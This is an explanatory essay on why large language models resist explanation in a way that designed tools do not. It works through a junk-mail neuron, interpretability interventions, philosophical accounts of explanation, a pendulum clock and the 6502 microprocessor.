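# Why AI models are harder to explain than the tools people build, and what a full explanation would need

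## What it means to understand a tool

Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are computer programs that continue a piece of text one word or part of a word at a time. People designed, paid for and sold these programs, as they do other tools. They differ from most tools in that nobody, including the engineers who make them, can fully explain how they produce their answers.

Engineers can explain how a toaster works part by part. Pushing down the lever lowers the bread and closes a switch. Current then flows through thin wires of a nickel-chromium alloy, which resist it and grow red hot. After a set time, a small circuit releases the catch, and a spring lifts the toast. An engineer can also explain why the alloy survives red heat in air (a layer of oxide protects it) and what a weaker spring would do. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott admits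 to not knowing exactly how a toaster oven works, but assumes that someone does. No one knows exactly how a language model works. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every leading AI company now has a team to find out what its own models are doing. People took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, which casts some doubt on VandeHei and Allen's view that no industry has had to investigate its own products this way before.

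### How a neural network computes

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetic units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that an automatic procedure has set and that stay fixed when the network is in use.

Take a single neuron that scores e-mails, with 1 meaning junk and 0 meaning ordinary mail. It has two inputs. One is the number of times the word "prize" appears, here 2. The other is 1 if the sender is in the address book and 0 otherwise, here 1. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, say 0.5 and −0.3, and adds one more parameter, the bias, say 0.1:

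(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −0.3) + 0.1 = 0.8

Many networks then apply a cut-off that turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. The result, 0.8, is the neuron's activation on this message. If neurons only multiplied and added, a stack of layers would be equivalent to one layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. With the cut-off, different neurons output zero on different inputs, so no single weighted sum can replace the stack for every input.

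Training is the procedure that sets the parameters. Suppose the message was junk, so its score should have been 1 instead of 0.8. A common measure of the error is the squared difference, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Calculus gives the rate at which the error changes with each parameter: −0.8 for the first weight, −0.4 for the second and −0.4 for the bias. A negative rate means that raising the parameter lowers the error, so the training program raises each one by a small fraction of the size of its rate. With a fraction of 0.05, the parameters become 0.54, −0.28 and 0.12, the same message scores 0.92, and the error drops to 0.0064. The training program calculated the weight of 0.54 for the word "prize" without anyone choosing it, and the next example will change it again.

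A language model has the same ingredients in far larger numbers. The program turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. Neurons in one layer take the activations of earlier layers as inputs, and units called attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's. The last layer scores every possible next word, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, such a model can have billions or even trillions of parameters. They start at random values because researchers don't know how to choose good ones in advance. The model then predicts the next word in its training text trillions of times, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Further training, with human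 feedback and rewards for solving hard problems step by step, turns the text predictor into an assistant.

### What the makers know and what they do not

The makers of a model know a great deal about it. They chose its architecture, meaning the number of layers and the operations that connect them. They wrote the training procedure and picked the goal, and they can print out every parameter after training. Outsiders lack some of these facts about a closed model like ChatGPT, but Trott points out that OpenAI's employees, collectively, presumably know them. The makers can also record every activation while the model answers a question. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

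Researchers don't know the procedure that a language model's numbers carry out. In the junk-mail neuron, a person chose what both inputs meant, so it's easy to see that the weight of 0.54 means each "prize" adds about half a point. Deep inside a language model, a neuron's inputs are the activations of other neurons, which nobody labelled. A researcher can know that a certain weight is 0.54, and exactly which multiplication it enters, without knowing what that multiplication is for.

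A second gap is that no theory predicts which abilities a model will develop. Training rewards a model for predicting words, but the model also becomes sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, and even to what a character in a story knows. Trott imagines people training a machine of cogs and levers to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes, then discovering to their surprise that it can drive.

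Researchers have worked out some of the procedure. In several language models, they have found a circuit, a group of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable task. This circuit looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Such discoveries are still piecemeal, and researchers make them after the model has been trained.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed that there is a gap, telling the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that one of the firm's partners later conceded it was.

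*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks are already explainable, in the senses of "explanation" that philosophers of science have used for decades. On one such account, to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws and circumstances. Replacing one law with a hundred smaller ones that jointly imply it makes the deduction harder to follow but no less valid. On another account, an explanation lists the parts of a mechanism and their activities without gaps, however long the list. By these standards, the parameters and the rules of arithmetic already explain every output. Erasmus and colleagues accept that an explanation can be intact and still be too complex for people to understand. They think many calls for "explainable" AI are really calls for explanations that people can understand better. The dispute is therefore largely about the word "explanation",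 and the makers of language models still lack the understanding.

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (2009) that understanding is an ability, not a feeling. A person who understands a thing knows what depends on what, and can therefore control, repair and predict it, and say what would happen if something were different. The more of this a person can do, the deeper their understanding.

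This test works less well for language models. Anyone with the parameters and enough computing power can find out what a model will do by running it, and can answer a what-if question by changing something and running it again. They can pass the test without working out the result beforehand. But for scientific understanding, Ylikoski also requires that a person be able to state the underlying principles, and running the model doesn't supply those, however many times it is run.

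Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, as their example of full understanding. Like an AI model, it contained many numbers, but they say its engineers could have explained exactly what each one meant and how changing it would change the program's play. They put interpretability research at less than a thousandth of that level of understanding. They admit they did not calculate the figure, so it is best read as an expression of how far away they think the goal is.

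### Interventions

To find out what a part does, researchers can change it on purpose and see how the output changes. Such a change is called an intervention. In the trained junk-mail neuron, setting the address-book weight to zero raises the score from 0.92 to 1.20, so that input had been lowering the score by 0.28. We could have learned this by reading the weight, but reading weights is rarely enough in a large network, where the effect of one part passes through many others.

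Researchers can intervene on a language model in several ways. They can edit a parameter, which changes the model permanently, or override an activation during a single answer. They can also record some activations while the model processes one text and insert them while it processes another, which has helped them find where a model stores certain facts.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case from 2024, when language models often claimed that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had collected statistics on which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the model gave the wrong answer, some of the most active positions were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave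 the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but observed that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

The intervention makes the case convincing, because the statistics showed only that some positions were active when the error occurred, and many things are active at any moment. But interventions can mislead too. Quanta Magazine reports that even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, changing another part of the model can sometimes alter its information about that concept. Some models contain several independent groups of parts that do the same job. In others, switching off one part causes the rest to take over its work, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the part was unused.

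### "Grown" and not built

People in the field often say that AI models are grown rather than built. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and interpretability pioneer, likes the phrase, and Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research told VandeHei and Allen that developers cannot design a model's specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software, and are instead "sort of growing it". The Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to raising a tomato plant, which a gardener can tend without knowing how it functions.

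Training an AI model is like growing a plant. An engineer picks the data, the architecture and the training goal, much as a gardener picks the seed and the soil, but neither shapes the internal structure by hand. This is how people can create a model without understanding it, which seems paradoxical only if we expect models to be like toasters and other tools that people design part by part.

Trott still has mixed feelings about the "grown" metaphor because it does not convey what is unknown or why. The metaphor has other problems. A tomato seed carries inherited instructions for making a tomato plant, whereas a network starts from random numbers, and every later change to them follows a rule that engineers wrote. Much of what happens inside a plant is also hard to observe, while everything in a network can be inspected. "Grown" therefore wrongly suggests that better observation would be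 enough to explain a network. Yudkowsky and Soares note that biologists know more about organisms than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though no biologist can read out the position of every atom. They attribute this partly to biology being older and better funded, but they also take it as a sign that understanding AI is hard.

### One person's understanding and everyone's

Most people cannot explain how a toaster works, and they tend not to notice. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in experiments published in 2002. They first taught participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as something like a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 as little more than a vague image. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers. *Understanding,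 fast and shallow* recounts that they then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items and rated themselves again. Next, they were asked a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could answer, and then given a short expert explanation. After each of these, they again rated how much they had known at the start.

The ratings fell as the tasks went on, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Their confidence fell much less for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films and for procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion seems to be mainly about mechanisms.

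A falling self-rating is indirect evidence, since a hard task could also make people more modest. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson tested people's knowledge directly in studies of bicycles. When asked where the chain goes, some participants chose arrangements with the chain looped around both wheels, which would make steering impossible. NPR Illinois (2015) reports that over a quarter of choices were wrong in one study and 43 percent in another. People who knew more about bicycles did better but still made mistakes.

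Keil suggested several causes of this overconfidence, which Ylikoski summarises. When people have the object in front of them, they mistake what they can see for what they know. They seldom have to give explanations, and they have no clear idea of what a complete one would contain. They also confuse one level with another, so that once they understand that brakes stop a car, they feel they understand the brake lines and brake pads too. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, and *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* treats mistaking the ability to operate a device for knowledge of its mechanism as one source of the overconfidence. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests a possible newer source, the habit of treating whatever a search engine or an AI could supply as one's own knowledge.

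Large language models differ from tools like zippers because nobody can write an expert explanation of them, even by pooling everything that everyone knows. Rozenblit and Keil could end their experiment with an expert explanation because somebody was able to write one. Ylikoski makes the general point that scientific knowledge belongs to a community with a division of labour. Knowledge of a toaster, for example, may be scattered among metallurgists, spring makers and circuit designers, but together they know all of it.

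Ylikoski also thinks that scientists are prone to the same illusion, and that in one respect they are worse placed than the participants, because they have no correct answer to check their understanding against. Interpretability researchers have the same problem. They may feel they understand part of a network when they see what it responds to, but that feeling is weak evidence that they do, which is another reason to intervene on the part and observe what changes.

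### Two senses of "level"

Discussions of "levels" of explanation confuse the kind of question someone is asking with the size of the parts in the answer.

The standard account of what it means to understand a tool comes from *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the vision scientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr held that fully understanding a machine that processes information requires answering three questions: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and how that procedure is physically carried out. His example is a supermarket cash register.

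The register does addition, and Marr explains why by looking at what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should add nothing to the bill. The order of the goods should not matter, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately. Buying an item and returning it should come to zero. Marr calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, but as stated they also allow other operations. A register that cubed each price, added the cubes and took the cube root would obey all of them, and would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. Such alternatives are ruled out by also requiring that any number of one-cent items cost that number of cents. Every price in whole cents then equals the price of a pile of one-cent items, so the rule about piles forces the total to be the ordinary sum. With this rule added, the argument still does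 what Marr wanted, which is to derive what the machine must compute from what a shop needs, without referring to how the machine works.

The procedure is a separate matter, and it requires a way of writing numbers and a set of steps that suits it. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and adding is easy in the first two and awkward in the third. A register that uses decimal digits can add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps, so one procedure can have very different physical forms. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

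Marr's three questions constrain one another only loosely, so answering one rarely settles the others. Dividing the problem into three is also not the only option. Six years earlier, Marr (1976) had listed four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with an extra one between the procedure and the hardware.

In the other sense, a level is the size of the parts an explanation describes. A cash register contains an adding unit, which contains logic gates, which contain transistors, which consist of silicon with traces of other elements. An explanation can stop at any of these levels, and describing smaller parts does not always make it better. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. A person who asks how it works wants to hear about gears, and would be right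 to reject an answer about quantum fields. Marr makes a similar point about a gas in a bottle. Physicists describe its temperature and pressure directly instead of writing an equation for every particle, though their description must agree with a description of the particles.

A complete account of a tool, such as people can give for a pendulum clock, involves both senses, because Marr's questions apply to parts of every size. The unit that adds one column in a binary register has its own task (to produce a digit and a carry from two digits and an incoming carry), its own procedure and its own transistors. The makers of a language model can answer these questions at the largest and smallest scales. They know the training goal of the whole model, the value of each parameter and the arithmetic it takes part in. They mostly cannot say what task each part in between performs or by what procedure,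 and often they cannot say where one part ends and the next begins.

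## A pendulum clock, explained from its purpose down to its metal

The purpose of a pendulum clock is to show the time of day, and its owner can measure its accuracy in seconds gained or lost per day. The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens invented it in 1656, and pendulums cut the daily error of clocks from about fifteen minutes to about fifteen seconds.

A grandfather clock has hands for hours, minutes and seconds. A descending weight on a cord turns the wheels that move the hands. If nothing held the wheels back, the weight would drop to the bottom of the case in moments and the hands would spin. The clock therefore needs something that repeats at a steady rate, and a way to let the wheels turn by a fixed amount each time.

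### From the pendulum to the hands

The pendulum, a heavy bob on a rod about a metre long, provides the steady rate. When the bob is a short distance s to one side, gravity accelerates it back along its path at about gs/L. Here L is the length of the pendulum and g is the acceleration of a falling object, 9.81 metres per second squared. At twice the distance the bob has twice as far to travel, but gravity also accelerates it back twice as strongly, so the journey takes the same time. Whenever the return acceleration is k times the distance, calculus gives a repeat time of 2π/√k. With k = g/L, the period, meaning the time for a swing out and back, is

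T = 2π√(L/g)

The bob's mass does not appear in the formula. For a period of two seconds, L must be 9.81 × 2² / 4π², or about 0.994 metres.

The pendulum controls the wheels through the escapement. An anchor-shaped piece rocks with the pendulum above a wheel with 30 pointed teeth. At each swing, one arm of the anchor lifts clear of a tooth, and the wheel turns by half the gap between teeth before the other arm stops it with a tick. Each full two-second period lets one tooth past, so the wheel, which carries the seconds hand, turns once in 60 seconds. As each tooth escapes, it slides along the arm and gives the pendulum a small push, which replaces the energy lost to friction and air. A 5-kilogram weight that descends 1.5 metres in eight days supplies about a ten-thousandth of a joule per swing.

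The minute hand must turn once while the escape wheel turns 60 times. The minute hand's wheel has 64 teeth and drives an 8-tooth gear, which turns eight times an hour. A 60-tooth wheel on the same axle as that gear drives another 8-tooth gear on the escape wheel's axle, turning it 7.5 times as fast. The two pairs give 8 × 7.5 = 60. Two more pairs, with ratios of 3 and 4, turn the hour hand at one twelfth the speed of the minute hand. Each pair of gears reverses the direction, and since there are two pairs between one hand and the next, all three hands go clockwise.

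### Ten degrees warmer

Suppose the clock keeps perfect time until the room warms by 10 °C, and then loses about 5 seconds a day. Gear ratios depend on the number of teeth, which heat does not change. We can therefore use the gears to predict correctly that the three hands will stay in step with one another, but not to explain why all three run slow.

The pendulum formula supplies part of the answer, since a longer pendulum swings more slowly. But it does not explain why the pendulum should get longer. For that we need to know that the rod is steel, and that steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree:

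0.994 m × 0.000012 × 10 ≈ 0.00012 m

The rod has grown by about the thickness of a sheet of paper, or 0.012 percent. The period depends on the square root of the length, so it grows by half that percentage, or 0.006 percent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the clock loses about 5 seconds a day (86,400 × 0.00006).

Metal expands when warmed because its atoms vibrate more widely and resist being squeezed together more strongly than being pulled apart, so their average spacing grows. But a clockmaker can correct the error without knowing this. Around 1726, the English clockmaker John Harrison made a pendulum from alternating rods of steel and brass, arranged so that the steel expands downwards and the brass upwards. Brass expands by about 19 millionths of its length per degree, so about 2.7 metres of steel and 1.7 metres of brass, set side by side in shorter rods, make a pendulum one metre long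 whose length barely changes.

### Six requirements for a full explanation

The clock suggests six things that a full explanation of a tool should supply:

1. what the tool is for, and how well it does it;
2. what its parts are, and how they fit together;
3. a derivation of the tool's behaviour from that arrangement;
4. why the parts behave as the derivation assumes;
5. when and how the tool fails;
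6. what would change if someone changed a part.

Most of these have a source in the philosophy of explanation, but none of the philosophers discussed here proposes the combined list.

The demand for a derivation draws most on *Technological Explanations* (Kroes, 1998), which argues that a design must explain how an object will do its job as well as describe the object to be built. Kroes's example is the Newcomen engine, which pumped water out of mines from about 1712. Steam fills a cylinder and a jet of cold water condenses it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushes the piston down, and a beam lifts the pump rods. Kroes explains the engine by combining physical facts, its design, and the actions of whoever opens and closes the valves. For the clock, the corresponding actions are winding up the weight and setting the hands.

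Someone could also predict tomorrow's error from a record of the clock's past errors at different temperatures, but the record wouldn't explain why warmth affects the clock. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that deducing a behaviour from other generalisations is not enough to explain it, and that an explanation must show how the parts are organised.

According to the philosopher Carl Craver, understanding a mechanism means knowing its components, what they do, and how their activities are ordered in space and time. Some pieces of an object are irrelevant to explaining a particular behaviour. *The requirements of mechanistic explanation* notes that a car's engine and petrol tank help to explain why it accelerates, but its mud-flaps do not. Similarly, a clock's carved wooden case does not help to explain how fast the hands turn.

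De Ridder (2006), in *Mechanistic artefact explanation*, objects that Craver's account leaves out the materials. A person who knows where every part is and what it does at each moment can still ask what enables the part to do that. A paperclip has no separate parts to describe, and it holds paper because steel wire springs back when bent. The warm clock supports this objection, since the missing fact is about steel, not layout. De Ridder also suggests stopping at the smallest components on the assembly drawing and leaving natural science to explain their properties. By this rule, an explanation of the clock should include how much steel expands but need not include the vibrating atoms.

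De Ridder's account also covers failure. A description of what each part ought to do helps a repairer find the part that isn't doing it. Some failures come from the limits of the derivation. The pendulum formula is exact only for very small swings, and a swing of θ radians to each side takes longer by a fraction of about θ²/16. A clock swinging 3 degrees each way loses about 15 seconds a day compared with the formula, and one swinging 2 degrees loses about 7. If old oil thickens and weakens the push until the swing shrinks from 3 degrees to 2, this effect alone makes the clock gain about 8 seconds a day, a change the simple formula doesn't predict.

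The question of what would happen if a part were different comes from Woodward (1997), who holds that an explanation should show how the outcome depends on the conditions that produced it. The account of the clock lets us answer many such questions. Raising the bob by a millimetre makes the clock gain about 43 seconds a day. An escape wheel with 31 teeth would take 62 seconds to turn, and the clock would lose about 46 minutes a day. The formula also shows how the clock would run where gravity is different. In the 1670s, the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock ran about two and a half minutes a day slower in Cayenne than in Paris, because gravity is weaker near the equator.

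Hitchcock and Woodward add the condition that an ideal intervention affects the outcome only through the thing it changes. Warming the room is therefore a poor test of the rod, because warmth also thins the oil. A better test is to keep the temperature constant, lower the bob by 0.12 millimetres, and see whether the clock loses the same 5 seconds.

De Winter (2011), in *A Pragmatic Account of Mechanistic Artifact Explanation*, doubts that one explanation is best for everybody. He imagines a machine in which a wooden box slides down a ramp, rides up a small elevator and slides down a second ramp. One explanation gives only this sequence, another adds the forces, and a third describes the oak and the lubrication. For an engineer who wants a fireproof version, the details of the oak are irrelevant. But before anyone had seen objects float in orbit, only a person who knew the forces could have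 predicted that the machine would fail there. The same is true of a pendulum clock, whose bob does not swing in orbit because nothing pulls it back.

De Winter is right that few people need a full explanation of a tool. His orbiting machine also shows why a community benefits from having one, since people may need a detail that seems unnecessary today to answer a question nobody has asked yet. The six requirements are best read as a test of what people can explain together, and any one person can be given much less detail.

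### What physics leaves out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) that a complete list of the atoms in a machine such as this clock, with their positions, would be meaningless until someone guessed how the machine works and what it is for. In his view, the laws of physics and chemistry govern a machine's materials, while its design restricts those materials so that the laws produce something useful. He called these restrictions boundary conditions, a physics term for circumstances that the laws don't determine. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, the laws of mechanics governed the balls, but he chose the angle. Similarly, the pendulum formula holds for any length, and clockmakers chose 0.994 metres because people count in seconds.

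Polanyi also observed that the laws of nature still hold when a machine breaks. They apply equally to a clock with a bent gear tooth and one that keeps time. The first clock is broken only in relation to what people want from it, so no one can list the ways a tool can fail without first knowing its purpose.

Polanyi concluded that machines and living things cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry. He had presented the argument to a panel in 1967, published by Holton, Polanyi and colleagues as *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?* At the panel, the philosopher Ernest Nagel pointed out that physical explanations always need boundary conditions as well as laws. To predict where a planet will be next month, an astronomer needs to know its current position and velocity as well as the law of gravity. If needing such facts made machines irreducible to physics, the same would be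 true of planets.

Nagel's objection refutes the argument from boundary conditions, but not a weaker claim about purpose. A physicist could calculate from the clock's full arrangement that one hand turns once an hour and another once every twelve hours, but not that anyone wants them to. Kroes reaches a similar conclusion about the Newcomen engine, whose beam could have turned a flywheel to drive spinning machines instead of lifting pump rods. The engine's design and the physics would be the same in both cases, so they cannot imply that its function is to pump water.

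People do infer purposes from structure, though not by strict deduction. In Kroes's example, archaeologists work out what a stone tool was for by asking which use would best explain its shape. Researchers face a similar task when they ask, following Marr, what a part of a trained neural network computes and why. They have less evidence, since nobody chose the part's function.

### Why a clock is easy to take apart

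A clock is also easier to explain because its main parts have little effect on one another. The gears would turn the same way with any device that let one tooth past every two seconds, and the pendulum would swing the same way with any gears that gave it the same push. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, called such systems "nearly decomposable" in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between them.

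Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room become about equally warm within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. In a table of how fast heat flows between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers form square blocks, one for each room, and the rest are small or zero. Each room behaves almost independently over a short time. Its effect on the other rooms over a long time depends only on its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the slow changes.

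The link between the gears and the pendulum is weak in the same sense. Thick oil on any gear affects the pendulum only by changing the strength of the push, so someone studying the pendulum needs to know how strong the push is, but not which gear is sticking. Layered designs in computing depend on a similar separation.

To explain why so many complex systems have this structure, Simon tells a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker answers, his unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so each watch takes 111 assemblies.

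Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Hora finishes a ten-part assembly in about nine out of ten attempts (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Tempus must add 1,000 parts without an interruption, which happens in about one of every 23,000 attempts. Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly and loses 20 times as much work at each interruption, while Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to finish for each watch. Since 20,000 × 20 / 111 is about 3,600, he concludes that Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long.

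This estimate is about double the correct figure because it counts only five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, when most of them reach the full ten. Adding n parts in a row without interruption takes an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01 additions. That is 10.6 for an assembly of ten, about 1,170 for Hora's whole watch, and about 2.3 million for Tempus's. The true ratio is therefore about 2,000. At one part a minute, Hora would need about twenty hours, and Tempus more than four years of nonstop work. The correction does not weaken Simon's point that complex things arise much faster when their intermediate stages are stable.

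Grouping also makes a system easier to understand. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts interact only within assemblies like Hora's, each of the 111 assemblies has 45 pairs, for a total of 4,995.

Simon himself raised the objection that the world may only seem to have this structure because we fail to notice or understand the parts that lack it. He thought the alternative, that we can understand the world because so much of it has this structure, was at least half the truth, but he did not claim to have settled the matter.

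The story also assumes that unfinished work falls apart, but a neural network has all its parts from the start, and training adjusts them together in small steps. Simon did extend his argument to searches for a solution, with the example of a safe that has ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief trying combinations at random would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, the thief would need only about 500.

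Training gets feedback similar to the safe's clicks, because calculus shows which way to move each parameter to lower the error. But the safe's dials are independent, so a thief who hears a click can leave that dial alone. In a network, the best value of one parameter depends on the others, so training keeps readjusting all of them and still finds good settings. A search can therefore be fast without nearly independent parts, so Simon's argument is not a reason to expect them in a trained network.

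## The 6502 microprocessor: thousands of parts, and still understood

The MOS Technology 6502 is a microprocessor, the part of a computer that carries out programs. It has 3,510 switching transistors on a piece of silicon about 4 millimetres across, yet engineers can explain it as fully as a pendulum clock. A small team led by Chuck Peddle designed it and drew the layout by hand with coloured pencils. It went on sale in 1975 for $25, and versions of it ran the Apple II and Commodore 64 home computers and the Atari and Nintendo games consoles.

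### One addition, from the program to the silicon

A program is a list of numbers in memory, which the 6502 reads one byte (eight binary digits) at a time. Suppose the accumulator, which stores the one-byte number the chip is working on, holds 6, and the next two bytes of the program are 01101001 and 00000111. The first byte is the code for "add with carry", and the second is 7 in binary. After this instruction, the accumulator holds 13.

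The 6502 needs a carry because one byte can only hold numbers up to 255. To add 300 and 500, a program splits them into 256 + 44 and 256 + 244 and adds the remainders first. The total of 288 is 256 + 32, so the accumulator keeps 32 and a one-digit store called the carry flag becomes 1. The program then adds 1 + 1 for the 256s, plus the carry, to get 3. The answer is 3 × 256 + 32, or 800. To add 6 + 7, a program must clear the flag first, because a leftover carry would make the answer 14.

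The chip works in step with a clock signal that ticks about a million times a second. On one tick, the chip fetches the instruction byte, and a circuit called the decoder turns the byte's pattern into signals on control wires. These signals connect the accumulator to one input of the arithmetic unit and the incoming 7 to the other. The sum returns to the accumulator while the chip fetches the next instruction.

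The arithmetic unit adds in columns, starting from the right. The four columns on the left contain only zeros here, and the other four work like this:

| | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit of the sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carry out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit for a column consists of logic gates, which output 0 or 1 depending on their inputs. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. In the textbook design, one XOR gate takes the column's two digits, and a second combines its output with the incoming carry to give the digit of the sum. The outgoing carry is 1 if both digits are 1, or if exactly one of them is and a carry comes in, which takes two AND gates and an OR gate to compute. In the fours column, both digits and the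 incoming carry are 1, so the first XOR gate outputs 0, the second outputs 1, and the outgoing carry is 1. This is correct because the three 1s add up to three, which is 11 in binary. The 6502's designers saved space with a different arrangement of gates that gives the same results.

A gate is made of transistors, which act as switches. A high voltage on one terminal lets current flow between the other two. In a NAND gate, whose output is the opposite of an AND gate's, two transistors sit one after the other between the output wire and ground. A third component weakly connects the output to the 5-volt supply. If both inputs are high, both switches conduct and the output drops to nearly zero volts. Otherwise, at least one switch blocks the path and the output stays high. One more transistor can reverse this output to make an AND gate. The switches work because a positive voltage on the controlling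 terminal draws electrons into the silicon beneath it, and these electrons carry the current.

This account also lets us work out what a fault would do. If the carry out of the twos column were always 0, the chip would add 6 and 7 and get 9, because the fours column would be missing a carry. It would still add 4 and 1 correctly.

### Why nobody has to think about 3,510 transistors at once

A programmer can use "add with carry" without knowing about gates, because the manual gives a specification, which is a statement of what the instruction does to the accumulator and the flags. The 6502's manual described 56 instructions, and anyone who had read it could write programs for the chip. In 1983 a successor, the 65C02, carried out the same documented instructions with a different kind of circuit that used a small fraction of the power. An explanation of a program in terms of instructions therefore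 applied to both chips, but one in terms of transistors would not have.

The lower layers are also built to keep their details from affecting the layers above. Voltages on a chip vary slightly, but a gate responds to any low enough voltage as a 0 and any high enough voltage as a 1. Its output is again clearly low or high, so small errors do not build up from gate to gate. Signals take time to travel, but each clock cycle is long enough for them to settle. An engineer designing an adder can therefore ignore exact voltages and delays, within limits.

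Reusing standard parts further reduces the amount to learn. All eight columns of the adder do the same job, so one explanation covers them all. Similarly, a person who understands one NAND gate understands every copy of it.

The computer scientist David Parnas studied how to divide a program so that people could understand and change its parts separately. His paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two designs for a program that makes an alphabetical index of lines of text, listing each line once under every word in it. The conventional design has one module, or part, for each step, such as reading, rearranging, sorting and printing. These modules all depend on how the text is stored in memory, so changing the storage format may mean changing every module. A reader also can't understand the printing module without knowing something about the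 others.

Parnas's alternative is to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hide each one inside a module. One module stores the text, and the others can request, for example, the third letter of the second word of line 5 without depending on how the text is stored. A new storage format then affects only that module. This principle, which programmers call information hiding, deliberately creates the weak links between groups of parts that Simon described. The 6502's manual hides the adder in the same way, so the makers of the 65C02 could redesign the circuits without requiring programmers to learn a new machine.

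### Treating the chip as a brain

Engineers know the layers of the 6502 because they designed them. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience could find those layers without prior knowledge of them. The idea had precursors. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, and *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers damaged with a hammer. Those that can't display video properly all have damage to the video card, so she correctly concludes that the card is necessary for video, but she still can't explain how the computer works.

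In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the experiment on a simulated chip. Another team had already dissolved the packaging of several 6502s in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through microscopes and worked out how all 3,510 switching transistors were connected. From the layout, that team inferred another 1,018 transistors, which connect the gates to the power supply. The simulation reproduced the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

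The researchers' standard for a satisfying explanation was that it describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, and how registers (small data stores such as the accumulator) and adders are made from gates and transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this account, so the researchers could compare each result with it.

The analysis began with the chip's wiring. An algorithm that sorts brain cells into types by their connections also sorted the transistors around three of the registers. One group held a digit from one clock tick to the next, two others mostly reversed signals, and another controlled the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. These groups reflect real differences in use, but the transistors are physically all of one type, and the sorting doesn't explain what the circuits compute. The simulation still could not have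 been built without the wiring diagram.

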